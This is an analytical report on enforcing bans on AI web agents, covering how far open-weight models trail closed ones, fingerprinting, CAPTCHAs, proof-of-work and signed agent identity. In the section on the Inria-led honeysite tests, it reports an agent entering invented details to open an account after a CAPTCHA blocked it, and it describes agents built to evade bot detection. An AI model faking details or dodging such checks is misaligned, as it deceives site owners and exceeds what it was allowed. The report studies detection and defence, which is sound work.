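The best open-weight model, a Qwen model, is more than 20 points behind the best closed one but far ahead of Kimi K3, which is over 20 times its size. Only 42% of Kimi K3's clicks moved the task forward, compared with 72% for the Qwen model and 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained it specifically for graphical interfaces. An earlier Qwen model of nearly the same size completed only 16.7% of the tasks, so open-weight agents can improve a lot without needing bigger computers.

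Agents built from open-weight models do worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed 66.7% of the tasks that used uncommon programs but only 32.9% of those set on uncommon desktop systems. Small models can do much worse than their OSWorld scores suggest. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a small model with a reported OSWorld score of 52.3% completed 5.7% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 68.3%. In *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated person's own computer, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of tasks perfectly, while a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model did so on 7.6%. This matters less to a ticket broker than to someone whose agent has to work across the whole web, because the broker buys from the same few sellers every week and can choose a model that handles their pages well.

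*OSWorld 2.0* tests longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several accounts. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. When each model could take only one action per step, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks, and MiniMax M3 and Kimi 2.6 completed 4.6% each. MiniMax M3 cost about $2.40 per task against $76 for Claude, or $52 per completed task against $411. An operator could benefit from the lower cost only if failed attempts did no damage and successful ones were easy to identify.

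All of these scores are somewhat noisy, and *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, cites evidence that single-run results are unreliable. The scores also come from test environments. *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own copies of websites, partly because live sites block bots, so its scores measure whether an agent can use a checkout page but not whether a ticket seller would let it load one.

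### How much of the score comes from the scaffold

A better scaffold can improve an agent without any change to the model. *OpenGCUA* has the model write a short program at each step, which can combine clicks, commands and calls to other software, instead of sending one click at a time. On 82 of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, scored with partial credit for unfinished work, this raised the average score of eight models from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100. It also cut the number of steps by 53%. The 19.6-point gain compares with a 27-point gap in partial credit between Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 in the tests that allowed one action per step. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 request several actions at once raised the share of tasks it completed from 13.9% to 18.2%.

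A better scaffold doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between open and closed models, because closed models can use it too. But a broker doesn't need the best agent, only one that can get through a checkout. A scaffold that replaces clicks with programs might especially help models like Kimi K3. Kimi K3 clicks badly, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) counts it among the open models that are now "genuinely capable" of much of the coding and agent work that customers pay Anthropic for.

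### How far open models trail closed ones

Published estimates of the lag range from about two months to a year, mostly because they measure different things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

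Epoch AI, a research organization, uses its own general index to average the lag of the best open models over several months of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks each kind of model can handle. Other estimates cover a single field, such as hacking.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Best open model on a general index, December 2026 | 3 months |
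| Epoch AI | Average on a general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on a broad set of tests | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a broad set of tests | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
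| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |

The 6-to-12-month estimate that Casper and colleagues quote is based on work from 2024 and 2025, so it is probably out of date.

Much of the disagreement over how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from the choice of test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI found the model within a few points of the leading closed models on a public set of science questions, but it scored 41.7% on an unpublished software test, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer lags on private tests are more believable.

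Open-weight models also lag further behind closed models on longer tasks. On narrow hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 about level with a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it was level with one released seven months earlier.

The OSWorld scores allow a rough estimate of the lag for web actions, which none of these estimates covers. Two of the closed models that scored 79–83% on the short tasks were released in April 2026, and open-weight models had passed 80% by September, a lag of about five months.

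### How long a closed-model ban lasts

Suppose closed models gained an ability *a* months ago and open models trail by *L* months. If only the providers of closed models enforce a ban on using that ability, operators can get it elsewhere in about

*L* − *a* months.

OpenAI's Operator was buying groceries in early 2025. Even if open-weight agents lagged a full year behind, a ban on simple purchases would have stopped working in early 2026 against people determined to evade it, if it relied on closed providers for enforcement.

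An agent "has an ability" here if it performs the task well enough for the operator's purpose. An agent that completes 55% of its purchases needs fewer than two attempts per sale on average, if the attempts are independent. At 20 cents an attempt, the tokens cost about 36 cents per order, which is negligible beside the hypothetical profit of $50 per ticket. Someone moving money between bank accounts would want a much more reliable agent, because a transfer to the wrong account costs more than a failed checkout. A ban on bank transfers could therefore outlast one on ticket buying, even though the two tasks involve similar clicks.

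For long office tasks like those in *OSWorld 2.0*, *a* is close to zero or negative, since even the best closed agent tested in June failed about four times in five. Hacking is somewhere in between. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the newest closed models. But Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet sent out to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Closed providers' filters can still keep the most advanced hacking abilities from most people for some months, but other serious attacks are already possible without those providers.

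The rule counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available. If a provider keeps a model to itself, as Anthropic is now doing with its next models, the public has to wait for an open model or a competitor's model to match it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the published scores earlier with private models, so that wait could be longer than the lags in the table.

### Hubs, hosts, cloud companies and licenses

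Other companies could still refuse to help the operator. A hub can remove a model, which can make it much less accessible, according to Casper and colleagues, though existing copies remain in use. To enforce a ban on ticket buying, however, a hub would have to remove every general-purpose model that can use websites. For Hugging Face, that would include GLM-5.2, which the company used to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Removal makes more sense for a model that someone has tuned for a single forbidden purpose, such as nudification. The uploader usually has to state that purpose on the model's page, or few people would download it.

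Many people who use an open-weight model pay a hosting company to run it. That company could filter requests or close accounts, just as OpenAI can. CAISI avoided such services in its tests and warned that they might give different results, especially for safeguards. Hosts are a weak control point because anyone with enough computers can offer the same model. A customer refused by one host can get identical weights from another, perhaps in another country, whereas a customer who leaves OpenAI may have to accept a worse model.

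A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows who pays for them but doesn't normally inspect what its customers run. It could check identities before renting out large groups of chips. This would affect people who want to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs such a group. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that misuse of the largest models will come mainly from well-resourced groups because these models need so much hardware. Identity checks would do little to stop agents from buying tickets, because the best open-weight model at operating a computer in Wang and colleagues' test can run on a powerful workstation. It needs about 125 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter.

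A license can forbid particular uses of a model. Epoch AI's database lists Gemma 4 31B as having restricted use, but GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor", so a license that prohibited ticket resale would not be open source. A restriction may influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation, but it won't stop a broker working from home, because the developer can't tell that the broker is using the model.

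Governments have mostly not regulated these control points. According to Mozilla's report, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly don't cover open models yet. In China, the standards body TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on clearly defined prohibited uses, which would at least give hubs a common rule to apply.

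### The argument from convenience

A ban can be useful even if determined people get around it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. Few of them will set up a model and a scaffold just to avoid typing a card number. A ban that binds the large providers would therefore probably prevent most of the forbidden actions that ordinary users would otherwise request.

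How much harm a ban prevents depends on who causes the harm. Suppose that 990 fans each have an agent buy two tickets, and ten brokers each buy 200. A ban that stops every fan and no broker stops 99% of the buyers but only about half of the ticket purchases (1,980 of 3,980). If the concert sells out, the ban prevents even less and leaves the fans worse off than no ban would, because the brokers can buy tickets that the fans' agents would have bought.

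The argument is stronger for nudification, where a ban that stops only casual users can still prevent a lot of harm. Much of the harm can come from people who each make a few pictures, often on impulse, and someone who would do that in a popular app may not bother to download and configure an image model.

The argument assumes that evading the ban stays inconvenient. But a company can build an open-weight model into a finished product, and its customers then need no more skill than ChatGPT users. Mozilla puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price, so such a product could be good and cheap. If the big providers all refused to buy concert tickets, other companies could make money by offering that service. A ban that relies on evasion being inconvenient would have to bind those companies too.

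## How websites detect AI agents

An operator who runs an open-weight model in a free scaffold controls every layer except the receiving platform. A ticket seller can see that a visitor wants to buy two seats, because the request arrives at its own server. But it doesn't know whether a person or an agent sent the request, which it needs to know to enforce a ban on agents alone.

Some agents give their name with every request. Chen, Chen and Karray found in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) that about one in five popular sites refuse a visitor based solely on a name that declares it an AI agent. To detect agents that don't declare themselves, sites rely on fingerprinting, which means recognizing a client by technical traits of its connection, browser or behavior.

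### What a site learns, and when

A site can look up which company a visitor's network address belongs to and whether anyone has reported abuse from it. An address in a data center suggests a program, because few people browse from one. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' addresses against a reputation service. The service classed 88% of the addresses used by ChatGPT's agent as data-center addresses, but only 1% of those used by Skyvern, another agent that runs in the cloud. An agent running on its owner's laptop has the same address as the owner.

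Next, the browser and the site set up an encrypted connection using TLS (Transport Layer Security). The browser's first message, the Client Hello, is unencrypted and lists the encryption methods and optional features, called extensions, that the browser supports. Different programs send different lists, so the site can compare the message with those of known programs before it sends any of the page. A widely used tool, JA4, condenses the message into a short code. In the tests, ChatGPT's agent always produced the same code, which no other tool shared. Agents that ran in an ordinary copy of Chrome mostly produced the same codes as a person using Chrome.

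The opening message can also reflect the machine rather than the agent. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that six agents fell into two groups based on the order they listed their encryption methods in. Chrome changes that order depending on whether the processor has built-in support for one of the methods, so the groups probably reflect the computers the agents ran on. A site that associates one order with agents might only be recognizing a type of rented server.

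Once the connection is open, the browser sends a request for the page that includes headers, short lines that give the browser's name and version, the user's language and the kind of content wanted. A site can check whether these headers are consistent with each other. In Kang and colleagues' tests, 89% of the requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, had combinations of headers that a real browser wouldn't produce.

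The page can then run a script that reads the browser's screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and dozens of other traits. The combination of values is often rare, even when each value is common. ChatGPT's agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual core count for a real computer. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded the same two values in a separate experiment.

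Websites get behavioral evidence last, from scripts that can record every key press, scroll and pointer movement. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a purpose-built website. The students moved the pointer continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked. Some agents typed with an average of less than 10 milliseconds between keys, and others pasted their text all at once. The students typed more slowly and much less evenly. However, Kang and colleagues recorded pointer movement between clicks for agents built on newer Claude, Gemini and GPT models, so the jumping pointer may not remain a reliable sign.

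To stop an AI agent's purchase, a site has to identify the agent before the last click, but observing behavior takes time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a classifier that used behavior alone kept improving for about three minutes, while one that also used browser traits improved for about one minute. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes.

### CAPTCHAs and proof-of-work

A site can also test visitors with a CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart), which is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Over two decades, CAPTCHAs have moved from distorted text to pictures, puzzles and small games, and machine learning programs can now solve many of the older kinds.

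Many newer CAPTCHAs require the visitor to do little or nothing. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 runs in the background and scores visitors using signals such as cursor movements, cookies and browsing history. The site chooses what score to accept. Turnstile, from the web security company Cloudflare, examines the browser and device in a similar way. Both are largely fingerprinting systems, so a person with an unusual browser can fail them, and an agent in an ordinary browser can pass.

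A proof-of-work challenge makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page opens. Anubis, a free system that does this, uses SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 64-digit base-16 number. Nobody knows how to predict the result without doing the calculation. Suppose the site sends a piece of text and requires the browser to find an addition that makes the result begin with *k* zeros. Each try succeeds with probability 1/16^*k*, so the browser needs 16^*k* tries on average, or 65,536 for four zeros. The site can check the answer with one calculation.

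Proof-of-work, which makes a visitor's browser do a calculation before a page loads, is much better suited to discouraging mass scraping than ticket buying. A person barely notices the delay, but a company that crawls thousands of protected sites has to pay for the calculation each time. A shopping agent opens only a few pages per purchase, in a real browser that can do the calculation. The tokens for one attempt can cost its operator 20 cents even with a cheap open-weight model, and the calculation adds very little to that.

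### Nine protected sites and twelve tools

Fayolle and colleagues, a group led by researchers at Inria, the French national computer science institute, tested these defenses on honeysites, websites built to record the programs that visit them. One site had no protection, and nine had one or more defenses. Each site showed a clock, an identifier that changed with every visit and a form for posting a message. To succeed, a tool had to get in and submit the form with the identifier from that visit, so it couldn't pass by reading an old copy.

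The researchers made 1,449 visits between January 28 and February 24, 2026. They used twelve tools and made 40 visits by hand as a human baseline. Three of the tools (cURL, wget and scrapy) only download pages. Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer let a script control a real browser. The other six were web agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT's agent and Skyvern. The table shows what each defense stopped when the agents ran in their normal modes.

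| Defense | Download programs stopped | Scripted browsers stopped | Web agents stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away | 1 of 3 | None | None |
| Blocking by declared name | 1 of 3 | None | None |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | All | None | Skyvern |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA that can require a click | All | All | Browser Use, Crawl4AI, Skyvern; Claude for Chrome with one of two models |
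| Anubis proof-of-work | All | None | None |
| Turnstile | All | All | ChatGPT's agent |
| Cloudflare's free bot-blocking settings | None | None | Crawl4AI |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Prosopo and Anubis | All | All | Browser Use, Crawl4AI, Skyvern; Claude for Chrome with one of two models |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Turnstile and Cloudflare's settings | All | All | ChatGPT's agent, Crawl4AI; Browser Use in the cloud with one of two models |

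OpenClaw passed every defense with both models tested, as did Claude for Chrome when running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anubis stopped no agents. Prosopo stopped the most, and adding three more defenses to it stopped no others. ChatGPT's agent solved the Prosopo challenge but got stuck at Turnstile, which left the page "verifying" until the agent gave up, without ever refusing it outright.

Fayolle and colleagues also counted a visit as blocked when the model, rather than the website, stopped it by refusing to continue. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA on 20 attempts, and some agents explained that their safety rules forbid bypassing checks that a visitor is human. In other attempts, Claude found the right place on the page but failed to click it. A seller can't rely on refusals, because an operator with an open-weight model can train the model not to refuse.

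Cloudflare's bot-blocking settings let through even the simplest download programs, which identified themselves by name. The logs showed that the settings acted only on traffic from known data centers, and the researchers' visits came from university addresses. The same programs might have been blocked if run from a rented server, so the result depends heavily on the network used.

When the Prosopo CAPTCHA blocked the agent Skyvern, it sometimes entered invented details to open an account with the company that makes the CAPTCHA, apparently to get access that way. A site that blocks one forbidden action may therefore lead an agent to take another.

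The stealth modes in Crawl4AI and Browser Use often made the tools easier to detect. Browser Use passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's bot-blocking settings in its normal mode but failed both in stealth mode. Crawl4AI passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile in its normal mode but failed both in stealth mode, although stealth mode did get it past the Cloudflare settings that had blocked its normal mode. Fayolle and colleagues found that the stealth modes gave the browser inconsistent combinations of traits that ordinary browsers rarely have.

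### Recognizing a tool that got through

A tool that passes a defense may still be recognizable. The researchers had matching records of the connection and the browser for 1,383 of the visits. They left out the download programs and trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit, or to recognize a person. It was right 59.6% of the time using only the network address, 45.4% using only the TLS code, and 80.6% using both. Browser traits alone gave 93.1%, and all the evidence together gave 99.3%. So the site had enough information to identify OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, even though none of the defenses used it to stop them.

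Fayolle and colleagues also scored how much each trait reveals. For a trait *A* (such as screen size), a value *v* (such as 1280 by 960) and a tool *t*, they multiply how stable the value is for that tool by how exclusive it is to that tool:

V(*A*, *v*, *t*) = P(*v* | *t*) × (1 − P(*v* | other tools)).

A value's score is the share of the tool's visits that show it multiplied by the share of other tools' visits that don't. Every visit by ChatGPT's agent showed a 1280-by-960 screen and no other tool's visits did, so that value scores 1. A value that appeared in half of a tool's visits and in 20% of all others would score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The attribute score, which rates the trait as a whole, is the sum of the scores of all its values.

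Because the shares P(*v* | *t*) add up to 1, the attribute score equals

1 − Σ P(*v* | *t*) × P(*v* | other tools).

A tool's score for a trait is the probability that the trait differs between a random visit by that tool and a random visit by another tool. Every tool scored at least 0.82 for its TLS code, yet the classifier was right less than half the time when it had only that code. A score of 0.82 means that 18% of these pairs share a code, which is enough to confuse many tools with one another. A trait that took a new random value on every visit would score almost 1 but wouldn't help a site recognize any tool.

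The experiment used free defenses with default settings, so a ticket seller with a paid service and its own security staff might stop more agents. The researchers note, however, that Cloudflare's paid bot protection adds controls but uses the same detection technology. The agents also ran on models available by February 2026, and newer ones would probably solve more CAPTCHAs.

The human baseline is the weakest part of the study because all 40 human visits came from the researchers themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux computers. Even a detector that made no mistakes on 40 independent visits could still wrongly flag as many as 7% of human visits (at 95% confidence). The researchers also recorded uninvited traffic to their sites for months but found no clear match with any of the six agents, so they couldn't test the classifier on agents outside the experiment.

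### Accuracy by type of evidence

Kang et al. and Wang et al. ran similar experiments that included behavior. Kang et al. compared six agents with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers. The table uses F1, which combines the share of a tool's visits that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct. An F1 of 100% means the classifier found every visit and made no false identifications.

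| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network address | 54.0% | – | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 85.2% | – |
| TLS | 41.5% | 74.4% | – |
| Request headers | – | 79.0% | – |
| Browser traits | 93.1% | – | 82.2% |
| Behavior | – | 100% | 99.9% |
| All evidence collected | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

Behavior was the strongest evidence in both experiments that measured it. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had such similar connections and headers that the classifier never correctly identified Gemini using either kind of data. Their typing and pointer movements, however, distinguished them completely. Wang and colleagues' classifier did worse with browser traits than Fayolle and colleagues' did, partly because three of the seven agents had identical traits on a Mac.

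A perfect score in a laboratory can be an artifact of the test setup. Kang and colleagues had participants use a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, so a classifier could have learned to recognize the laptop instead of the people. To check for this, they removed the features most likely to identify a machine or network. The F1 score fell to 71.1% for TLS and 74.1% for headers, but the combined score stayed at 100%. This is reassuring about the method, but the study covered only 30 people on one test site.

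These scores also come from complete visits. Kang and colleagues' combined classifier exceeded 60% F1 after three requests, when it had little behavior to analyze. Detection at that level might justify showing a visitor a CAPTCHA, but it is too unreliable to justify refusing a sale.

### When the agents or the tasks change

A detector in real use will meet pages, agents and habits that were missing from its training data. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third. When the classifier used only behavior, F1 fell from 99.9% to between 63% and 80%, depending on the task. When it also used browser traits, F1 stayed between 93% and 97%. A ticket seller would do best to collect training examples on its own checkout page, and new ones whenever it redesigns the page.

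Many existing detectors classify visitors only as human or bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors on human visits and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. Three of the four misclassified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth classified them all as bots, but relied on features that happened to be missing from the agents' sessions. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category and trained the detectors on examples of it, the detectors identified every agent session.

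When the agents imitated human behavior, detection stayed at 100% at all four levels of effort. But the agents all controlled the browser through Playwright, and the detectors were picking up traces of Playwright rather than anything about how a language model makes decisions. The result is useful because much of the software for building web agents relies on Playwright or something very similar, but it is little evidence of whether a site can detect agents that control the browser in another way.

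The people and agents also did different tasks. The people were recorded solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read pages and logged in. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the test using only features that occur in both kinds of session, and the detectors still found every agent.

*Known By Their Actions* addresses the narrower problem of identifying which model is behind a visitor already known to be an agent. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls, key presses and timing of agents built on 14 models as they carried out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. Within one scaffold, their classifier identified models with an F1 of up to 96%. Average F1 rose from 27% after 10 recorded events to 72% after 100.

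The classifier relied mostly on timing. When the researchers altered the time between an agent's actions, it did much worse, but retraining it on the altered sessions restored most of its accuracy. It then relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked. Switching to a different scaffold reduced accuracy further, almost to chance. A classifier trained on both scaffolds reached an F1 of 74% to 81%, so a site would need examples of each combination of model and scaffold. Models missing from the training data were hard to flag as unknown, and the classifier rated some of them as more familiar than the known models.

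A seller can refuse a purchase without knowing which model an agent runs on. If the seller could identify a hosted model, it could report rule-breaking to the provider, which can close the account. But a malicious site could use the same technique to choose the attack most likely to work on a visiting agent.

All this evidence comes from agents that made little effort to avoid detection or changed only part of how they worked. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026) that an agent they had built to avoid detection passed every check they tested, although the timing between its actions could still help to identify it. The finding that sites can tell all agents from people therefore holds only for the agents in the earlier studies. A seller can expect to recognize most customers' shopping assistants, but will find it much harder to detect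 agents used by a broker who can pay for custom software.

### How many people a good detector flags

Even an accurate detector can flag a lot of people when most visitors are human. In a made-up example, a ticket seller has a million sessions, 2% of them from agents. Its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of humans.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 agent sessions | 19,000 | 1,000 |
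| 980,000 human sessions | 9,800 | 970,200 |

The detector catches 19,000 agents, misses 1,000 and flags 9,800 people, so about a third of the flagged sessions are human. If *p* is the share of sessions that come from agents, *d* the share of agents caught and *f* the share of humans wrongly flagged, the share of flagged sessions that really are agents is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here that comes to 66%. Catching every agent would raise it only to 67%, while cutting the share of humans wrongly flagged to 0.1% would raise it to 95%. A seller that wants to avoid turning away fans should therefore focus on wrongly flagging fewer people.

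The share of sessions that come from agents matters just as much. If it were only 0.2%, 16% of the flags would be correct. In the first minutes of a popular sale it might be 30%, and almost 98% of the flags would be correct. A seller could reasonably block flagged visitors during the sale and just monitor them at ordinary times. But at 30%, the detector would miss 15,000 agent sessions in every million sessions overall. If each of those agents bought four tickets, they would take 60,000, more than most arenas hold.

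The harm a mistake does depends on how the site treats flagged visitors. Blocking them all would deny 9,800 people a chance at the seats. A CAPTCHA would let most of those people continue, but also any agent that can solve it, as OpenClaw did in the Inria-led tests.

The 1% in the example is plausible for a laboratory. Choudhary and colleagues' three-category detectors misclassified between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions, always as ordinary bots rather than agents. Rates on a real site could be higher because these studies tested a narrow group of people. Wang and colleagues, for example, recruited undergraduates at one university. People who navigate by keyboard, dictate their text or let a password manager fill in forms may produce few of the pointer movements and key presses that marked those students as human. None of these studies measured how often a detector would mistake such people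 for agents, and a seller that blocked such people could shut out many disabled customers.

### Agents in the user's own browser

The hardest agents to detect are those that work inside the user's everyday browser, as the Claude for Chrome extension does. The extension connects from the user's home IP address, Chrome sends its usual opening message, and the screen size and fonts are those of the user's computer. It can also use the cookies already stored in the browser, so the visit may come from a logged-in customer with years of past orders. Most of the evidence that identifies a cloud agent is missing, because that evidence describes the computer and browser, which here belong to the customer.

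OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which passed every defense in the Inria-led tests, both ran this way. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. The controls fully blocked only Manus, a cloud agent they probably detected by its name. They also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but those companies' agents were running in browsers on the researchers' own computers and still finished their tasks. Perplexity's agent was built into Comet, a browser that Amazon has tried to keep out of its store.

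The remaining signal is behavior, which identified agents well when an agent carried out the whole visit. In practice, a person might find the concert, log in and choose the seats, then let the agent fill in the checkout form. Most of the behavior in the session would then be the person's, and the agent's part might last a few seconds. None of these studies tested sessions that a person and an agent shared.

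Even a correct detection is also hard for a seller to act on. If the seller blocks the address or the account, it loses a genuine customer and perhaps everyone else in the household. It could instead let the agent browse and fill in the form but require the customer to click the final button. That would match the ban on buying and still allow the agent's other uses. But to enforce this, the seller would have to tell from a single click whether a person or an agent made it.

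## Signed agent identity and checks on the action itself

A ticket seller that can't tell whether a person or an agent clicked "Buy" has two options that involve less guesswork. It can rely on agents to identify themselves, which some now do with cryptographic signatures. Or it can set an action check, a condition that every buyer has to meet, with or without an agent.

### Robots.txt and declared names

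The oldest way to turn programs away from a website is robots.txt, a text file where the owner lists the parts of the site that particular bots should stay out of. A bot gives its name in the user-agent string, a header it sends with each request. Both depend on the honesty of the bot's operator, because a bot can ignore the file and send any name, including the Chrome browser's.

A seller could approximate the ticket ban by using robots.txt to close only its checkout pages to agents. But several AI companies follow the file only when they crawl the web automatically, not when a user requests the visit. OpenAI tells site owners that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, its name for user-requested visits. Google says its user-triggered programs "generally ignore" robots.txt. These include Google-Agent, the name for agents on Google's servers that browse and carry out actions. Perplexity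 takes the same position, according to Search Engine Journal.

Anthropic promises that its equivalent, Claude-User, and two other bots that fetch pages will obey robots.txt. It has separate documentation for the browsers it hosts for Claude to complete tasks, which use the name Claude-Agent.

The companies that ignore robots.txt argue that the user, not a bot, decided to visit. That argument is reasonable for reading a page, since Chrome doesn't check robots.txt either. It is weaker for a purchase, where the seller may object precisely to software acting for the user.

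A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the bots that follow robots.txt until OpenAI removed that wording. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User and two other bots each opened forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. Only 9% of European sites turn away Claude-User.

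Robots.txt also falls short here because it lists pages, not actions. Researchers have proposed permission files for web agents that would cover actions. A ticket seller could publish a file that lets agents search for concerts and choose seats but requires a person to confirm the payment. An honest operator's scaffold could then check each tool call against the seller's rule.

A signal of this sort already exists for AI training. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic began recognizing a machine-readable preference against training that follows a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A rule in a site's robots.txt that names Anthropic's training crawler overrides this general preference. A permission file for purchases would need a similar order of precedence, so that a seller could forbid agents in general to pay but make an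 exception for one partner.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025.

| What the documentation shows | Agents out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |
| A stable user-agent string and a list of network addresses | 7 |
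| A user-agent string like Chrome's, sent from a home or local address | 6 |
| A statement that the company's crawlers obey robots.txt | 6 |
| Signed requests | 1 |

Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose what they are even though the disclosure is undocumented. Also, 13 of the 30 are business tools, many of which work mainly in a company's own databases. The six that resemble human visitors matter more to a ticket seller. The developer of one agent, Browser Use, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

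### How an agent signs a request

ChatGPT's agent was the only one in the index that signed its requests. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison examined the headers it sent and found the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac, although another header gave the operating system as Linux. A signature further down in the headers identified the agent as ChatGPT's.

Agents can sign their requests using Web Bot Auth, whose current specification is an IETF draft from September 2026. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why an agent might send both Chrome's name and a signature. Some pages display properly only in a browser they recognize, so the agent identifies itself as Chrome and uses the signature to tell the site who sent the request. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

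The agent's company begins by creating a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed address on its own domain. The two keys work together as follows:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible, and changing one character of the message invalidates the signature. Here the message is a set of chosen parts of the web request. The agent's software signs them and adds three headers to the request.

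| Header | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Signature-Agent | The web address that leads to the company's public keys |
| Signature-Input | Which parts of the request the signature covers, when the agent signed them, when the signature expires and which key it used |
| Signature | The signature itself |

When the request arrives, the ticket seller reads the address and fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy. It then picks out the right key and verifies the signature. Meunier and Major require the seller to look up the address and the key as a pair. If it searched its stored keys by key alone, an impostor could sign with his own key, which the seller had stored earlier, and put another company's address in the header. The seller would find the signature valid and attribute the request to the wrong company.

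The check can also be inconclusive, for instance when the directory is offline. Meunier and Major recommend keeping this outcome separate from an invalid signature and treating it as one more clue about the visitor.

The protection a signature gives depends on which parts of the request it covers. It must cover at least the site's domain name. If it covers only that, it is valid for any request to any page on the site until it expires. Someone who obtained the agent's request for Friday's concert dates could attach the same signature to a ticket order. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because Cloudflare doesn't check for reused signatures.

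An order for four seats is usually in the body of the request, the part that carries form data. The signature covers the body only if the agent also computes and signs a digest, a short code that changes whenever the body does. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most bots only fetch pages. A seller that wants proof that a particular agent ordered four seats, not two, must require it.

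Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that sites needing to respond quickly can answer a request first, verify its signature afterwards, and apply any penalty to the sender's later requests. This is sensible for a news page but not for a ticket checkout, where the seats would be sold before the signature was checked.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at the given address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that the signature doesn't tell a site who runs the agent. Nor does it show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorized the request.

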